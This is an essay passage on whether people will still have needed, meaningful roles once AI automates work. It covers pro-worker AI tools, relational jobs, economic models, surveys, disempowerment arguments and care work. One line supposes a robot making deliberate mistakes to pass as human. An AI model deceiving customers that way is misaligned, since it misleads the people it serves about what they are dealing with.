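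This is the most promising policy so far by the test of whether anyone needs the person, because the mechanic's skill affects whether the plane is safe. Acemoglu and colleagues think companies invest too little in such tools, partly because they expect more profit from automation and partly because many AI researchers' highest goal is to build machines that surpass people at everything. Their proposals include public investment in AI for health care and education, stronger competition, a say for workers, and legal protection against companies that copy workers' expertise. They would also change the US tax system, which favours investment in capital over investment in labour.

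Gans argues in *wtf is pro worker ai* that the definition of pro-worker AI contains conflicting goals. Expertise commands high pay partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads a skill to more people can make that skill less valuable. Universal schooling made literacy less valuable to the few who already had it, yet nobody calls schooling anti-worker. He also thinks a tool's effects are hard to predict, since an AI aid for teachers might make good teachers more effective or might let far more people teach. He wants economists to identify what the market fails to price before governments favour some inventions over others. Gans's work suggests one candidate, the loss of meaning that developers impose on workers without paying for it.

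Time may be a bigger problem than the definition. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that AI is better suited to helping people than to replacing them, because an assistant can be useful even if it makes mistakes, while an automatic system must be nearly flawless. That advantage shrinks as AI becomes more reliable. The mechanic's assistant would also learn from thousands of faults that experienced mechanics had dealt with, and a company would need the same records to train an AI to replace her. Steering AI could still give people years of useful work, but it can't ensure that their work will always be needed.

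### Jobs that customers want a person to do

Some jobs might last because customers want a person to do them. Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making and tried to run its cafés with fewer staff, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas. The economist Alex Imas opens his 2026 essay *What will be scarce?* with this example. He expects many people to find work in what he calls the *relational sector*, where the person is part of what the customer pays for. It includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality, crafts and the arts.

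Imas's argument starts with farming. About 40 per cent of American workers worked in farming in 1900 and less than 2 per cent do today, because machines made food cheap and people can only eat so much. People spent their extra income on other things, so workers moved to the industries that made those things. He thinks AI will do the same to everything machines can make. Rich households already spend an unusually large share of their money on restaurants, entertainment and education.

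He adds that people want things more when others can't have them, and that AI weakens this appeal. In an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. They valued a human-made print 44 per cent more when it was the only copy than when there were many, but an AI-made print only 21 per cent more. They seem to have felt that an AI picture could always be reproduced.

Korinek and Juelfs call such work *nostalgic jobs* and set three conditions for them to survive.

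The first is that customers can tell a person from a machine. This is easy in a café but harder online, and a robot could make small mistakes on purpose to seem human. Imas's bidders knew which prints involved AI because the researchers told them. Governments could require labels, and Imas expects some people to make a living by certifying who made what.

Customers must also want a person even when a machine does the job as well or better. Many would probably choose a human therapist. It is less clear that they should choose a human judge if a machine gives fairer verdicts, or a human driver if driverless cars kill fewer people. Korinek and Juelfs say that insisting on people in such cases could seem "brutish".

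Finally, customers need enough money to pay. If the owners of AI companies had nearly all the money, everyone else would have to compete to cook and sew for a few rich households. A basic income would help because it would give ordinary people money to spend on one another's piano lessons and haircuts. Korinek and Juelfs treat income as a limit on nostalgic jobs, but it is also the condition a government could most easily meet.

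### Whether customers would keep paying

Even if all three conditions hold, other attractions may compete for customers' money. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell first shows how well human work could do. Suppose people's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L is the amount of human work, which stays at 1. At most, machines can add 10 to satisfaction and people can add 1. Prices match how much people want one more unit, which is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human work. When K is 1, people spend about 9 per cent of their money on human work. When K is 5 they spend 52 per cent on it, and when K is 10 they spend 99 per cent, because they already have nearly all the machine-made goods they could want.

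Trammell doubts that this will happen. Land and other natural resources may also stay scarce, and companies will keep inventing new things to want. Customers also have limited time. He gives a second formula,

u = (1 − L)·N(1 − e^(−K)) + L,

in which L is now the share of their time that people spend on human-made goods and N is the quality of what machines offer. If N is 2 and K is very large, an hour with a machine is worth 2 and an hour with a person is worth 1, so nobody would choose the person even for free. Trammell points out that many passengers who like driverless taxis would already turn down a free ride with a human driver.

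His main subject is workers' share of all income, which matters less here than how many people have a role. In a vast economy, even a tiny share could pay a great many music teachers. Imas accepts that labour's share may fall, but replies that the sectors he has in mind already employ nearly 50 million Americans. The point about time is more troubling, because it would leave the music teachers without pupils. It applies best to taxi rides and entertainment, where people mostly want the ride or the show, and less well to a lonely hospital patient, who has plenty of time and may want a visitor because the visitor is a person.

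It is also unclear what sort of contribution these jobs would make, because they might please customers partly by making other people worse off. For example, a customer might enjoy his handmade suit mainly because his neighbours can't have one.

### What people say they would choose

In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 52 per cent of people preferred guaranteed jobs with shorter hours and better conditions to guaranteed incomes. Some may have been choosing a better job than the one they had. Only 26.6 per cent said that their current job met their own definition of a good one. People who were short of money and disliked their job were about evenly split between guaranteed jobs and guaranteed incomes.

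Other answers depended heavily on the question. Asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57 per cent chose free public services and only 10 per cent chose cash. Asked how a worldwide AI fund should deliver its money, 67 per cent chose cash sent directly to people, and 9 per cent chose government grants or better public services. The Project suspects that people want the services but don't trust their governments to run them, since 56 per cent said they distrusted theirs. But the first question was about a person's own community and the second about a global fund, so people may have wanted different things from each.

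The sample is another reason for caution, because respondents signed up online and two-thirds were under 35. They were also worried about automation, though not opposed to every use of it. According to Time, 40 per cent expected AI to take over their job within ten years and 21 per cent thought it should.

A larger American poll had similar results. Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 people to imagine a world where robots and AI did almost all paid work. Bharat Ramamurti, a former White House economic adviser, described the results in The Bully Pulpit's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*. Americans preferred a job guarantee to a basic income, though how strongly depended on the wording. Consistent Democratic voters leaned towards a basic income, while Trump voters, swing voters and non-voters preferred guaranteed jobs. Young people were keener than most on the freedom to pursue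 their interests, but fewer than 30 per cent of them saw it as a good thing.

Ramamurti concludes that governments should work out what a practical job guarantee would look like. The polls support that, but they can't show that people would be happy with the jobs. If machines did almost all paid work, they could also do many of the guaranteed jobs, but people who choose a job in a survey are probably picturing one where they are needed.

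### Power without work

People may also need to be useful in order to protect themselves. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies have served people's interests partly because they depended on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, those in charge will have less reason to listen to everyone else, who will have fewer ways to force them to, even if no AI seizes power.

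Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), comparing AI with oil. Rulers who live on oil money can often neglect schools and hospitals because their income doesn't depend on a healthy and educated population. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same. The call handler on a basic income could not go on strike if the government cut her payments.

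A guaranteed job would not give a worker bargaining power unless somebody needed the work. If the government paid her to count lamp-posts and she stopped, it would save her wages and nobody would notice. Tools that depend on skilled people preserve some of those people's bargaining power, but only while that dependence lasts. Airline mechanics, for example, have bargaining power because an airline can't fly safely without them.

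The usual reply is that people could rely on votes and ownership instead of work. Pensioners can't strike, but politicians in rich democracies are often afraid to cut their pensions because so many of them vote. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has good schools and hospitals. If every citizen owned a share of the AI companies, people would have an income that did not depend on an annual budget. Americans seem open to this. In the Blue Rose poll, the most popular answer to who should own robots and AI systems was every citizen, in equal shares.

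This reply is reasonable but doesn't fully answer the worry. Today's pensioners live among workers who pay for their pensions and expect to draw pensions themselves. Votes and shares also give people power only if officials respect election results and courts enforce property rights, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions would stop protecting these rights once they no longer needed people. Drago and Laine accept much of the reply, since they want stronger democratic institutions as well as AI that keeps ordinary people economically valuable. If they are right about the danger, it would be wise to spread ownership and strengthen those institutions while workers can still bargain for both.

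### Whether governments should supply meaning

Many liberals think the state should not try to keep people in contributing roles, because a government should not favour one idea of a good life over another. Philosophers call this view *neutrality*. On this view, people who want meaningful work can look for it in the labour market, and those who prefer surfing can work less.

Susskind argues in *Work and meaning in the age of AI* that a government can stay neutral about where people find meaning only if the market offers enough jobs to choose from. If AI takes most of them, creating jobs favours work over other sources of meaning, while doing nothing favours family, community and whatever else remains. He thinks the choice between a basic income and a job guarantee usually depends on whether people can find meaning outside work, even when the debate is framed in other terms. Those who believe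 they can't tend to want guaranteed jobs, and those who believe they can tend to want a basic income.

Susskind distinguishes two kinds of neutrality. *Strong neutrality* means that policies help every way of life equally, which no government achieves. Pensions, for example, encourage people to take their leisure at the end of their lives. *Weak neutrality* requires only that governments not aim to promote one way of life. Pensions may meet this standard, since their purpose is to give old people an income. Susskind expects AI to make even weak neutrality impossible, because nobody can make a full case for either policy without some view of what makes life good.

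He may be drawing this conclusion too quickly. A government could choose a basic income because its citizens disagree about how to live, but the policy would suit some of them better than others. Someone who loves the piano can spend her basic income on lessons, but someone who wants to be needed can't buy that. A government could help the second person without deciding that everyone ought to work. Britain already teaches children to swim and lets people into museums free, as Susskind notes, and it doesn't make adults do either. It could fund hospital visiting in the same way, for anyone who wanted to join.

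### Sharing the care that remains

In *Productive Justice in the 'Post-Work Future'*, Althorpe and Finneron-Burns are less worried about people who want a role. They argue that people could find income, skill, community and meaning outside work, but not social contribution, because they define work as activity that meets other people's needs. By contribution they mean being useful beyond one's own circle, so favours such as taking a depressed friend out for golf don't count. But they doubt that losing it would matter much. They suggest that people value contribution because they depend on one another, and might value it less if machines ended that dependence.

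Althorpe and Finneron-Burns think emotional care is the one kind of work that would remain. Robots might wash and feed an old man, but he also needs someone to listen to his stories and care about him. They expect women to do most of this work unless governments intervene, because free time alone doesn't seem to change who does it. In the figures they cite for families where the mother had a job and the father stayed at home, fathers spent 19 hours a week on childcare and mothers spent 21.

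Their main concern is therefore to share the burden of care fairly, and they suggest that the state could require everyone to provide some of it. They accept that this would be coercive, but think it reasonable to stop men from living at leisure on women's work. The plan would give everyone a role that somebody needs filled, which none of the other policies can promise. But they also argue that robots can't provide this care because robots feel nothing for the patient, and someone who visits only because the law requires it may not feel much either. They admit that some of the people the state sends might be neither good at caring nor interested in it.

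If care were the last work people needed from one another, it would be a benefit to share as well as a burden. The former call handler might want far more than her quota, and her neighbour might want none. Letting them swap would please both and give the patients a more willing visitor. But if most of the people taking extra shifts were women, the swaps would bring back the inequality the scheme was meant to prevent.
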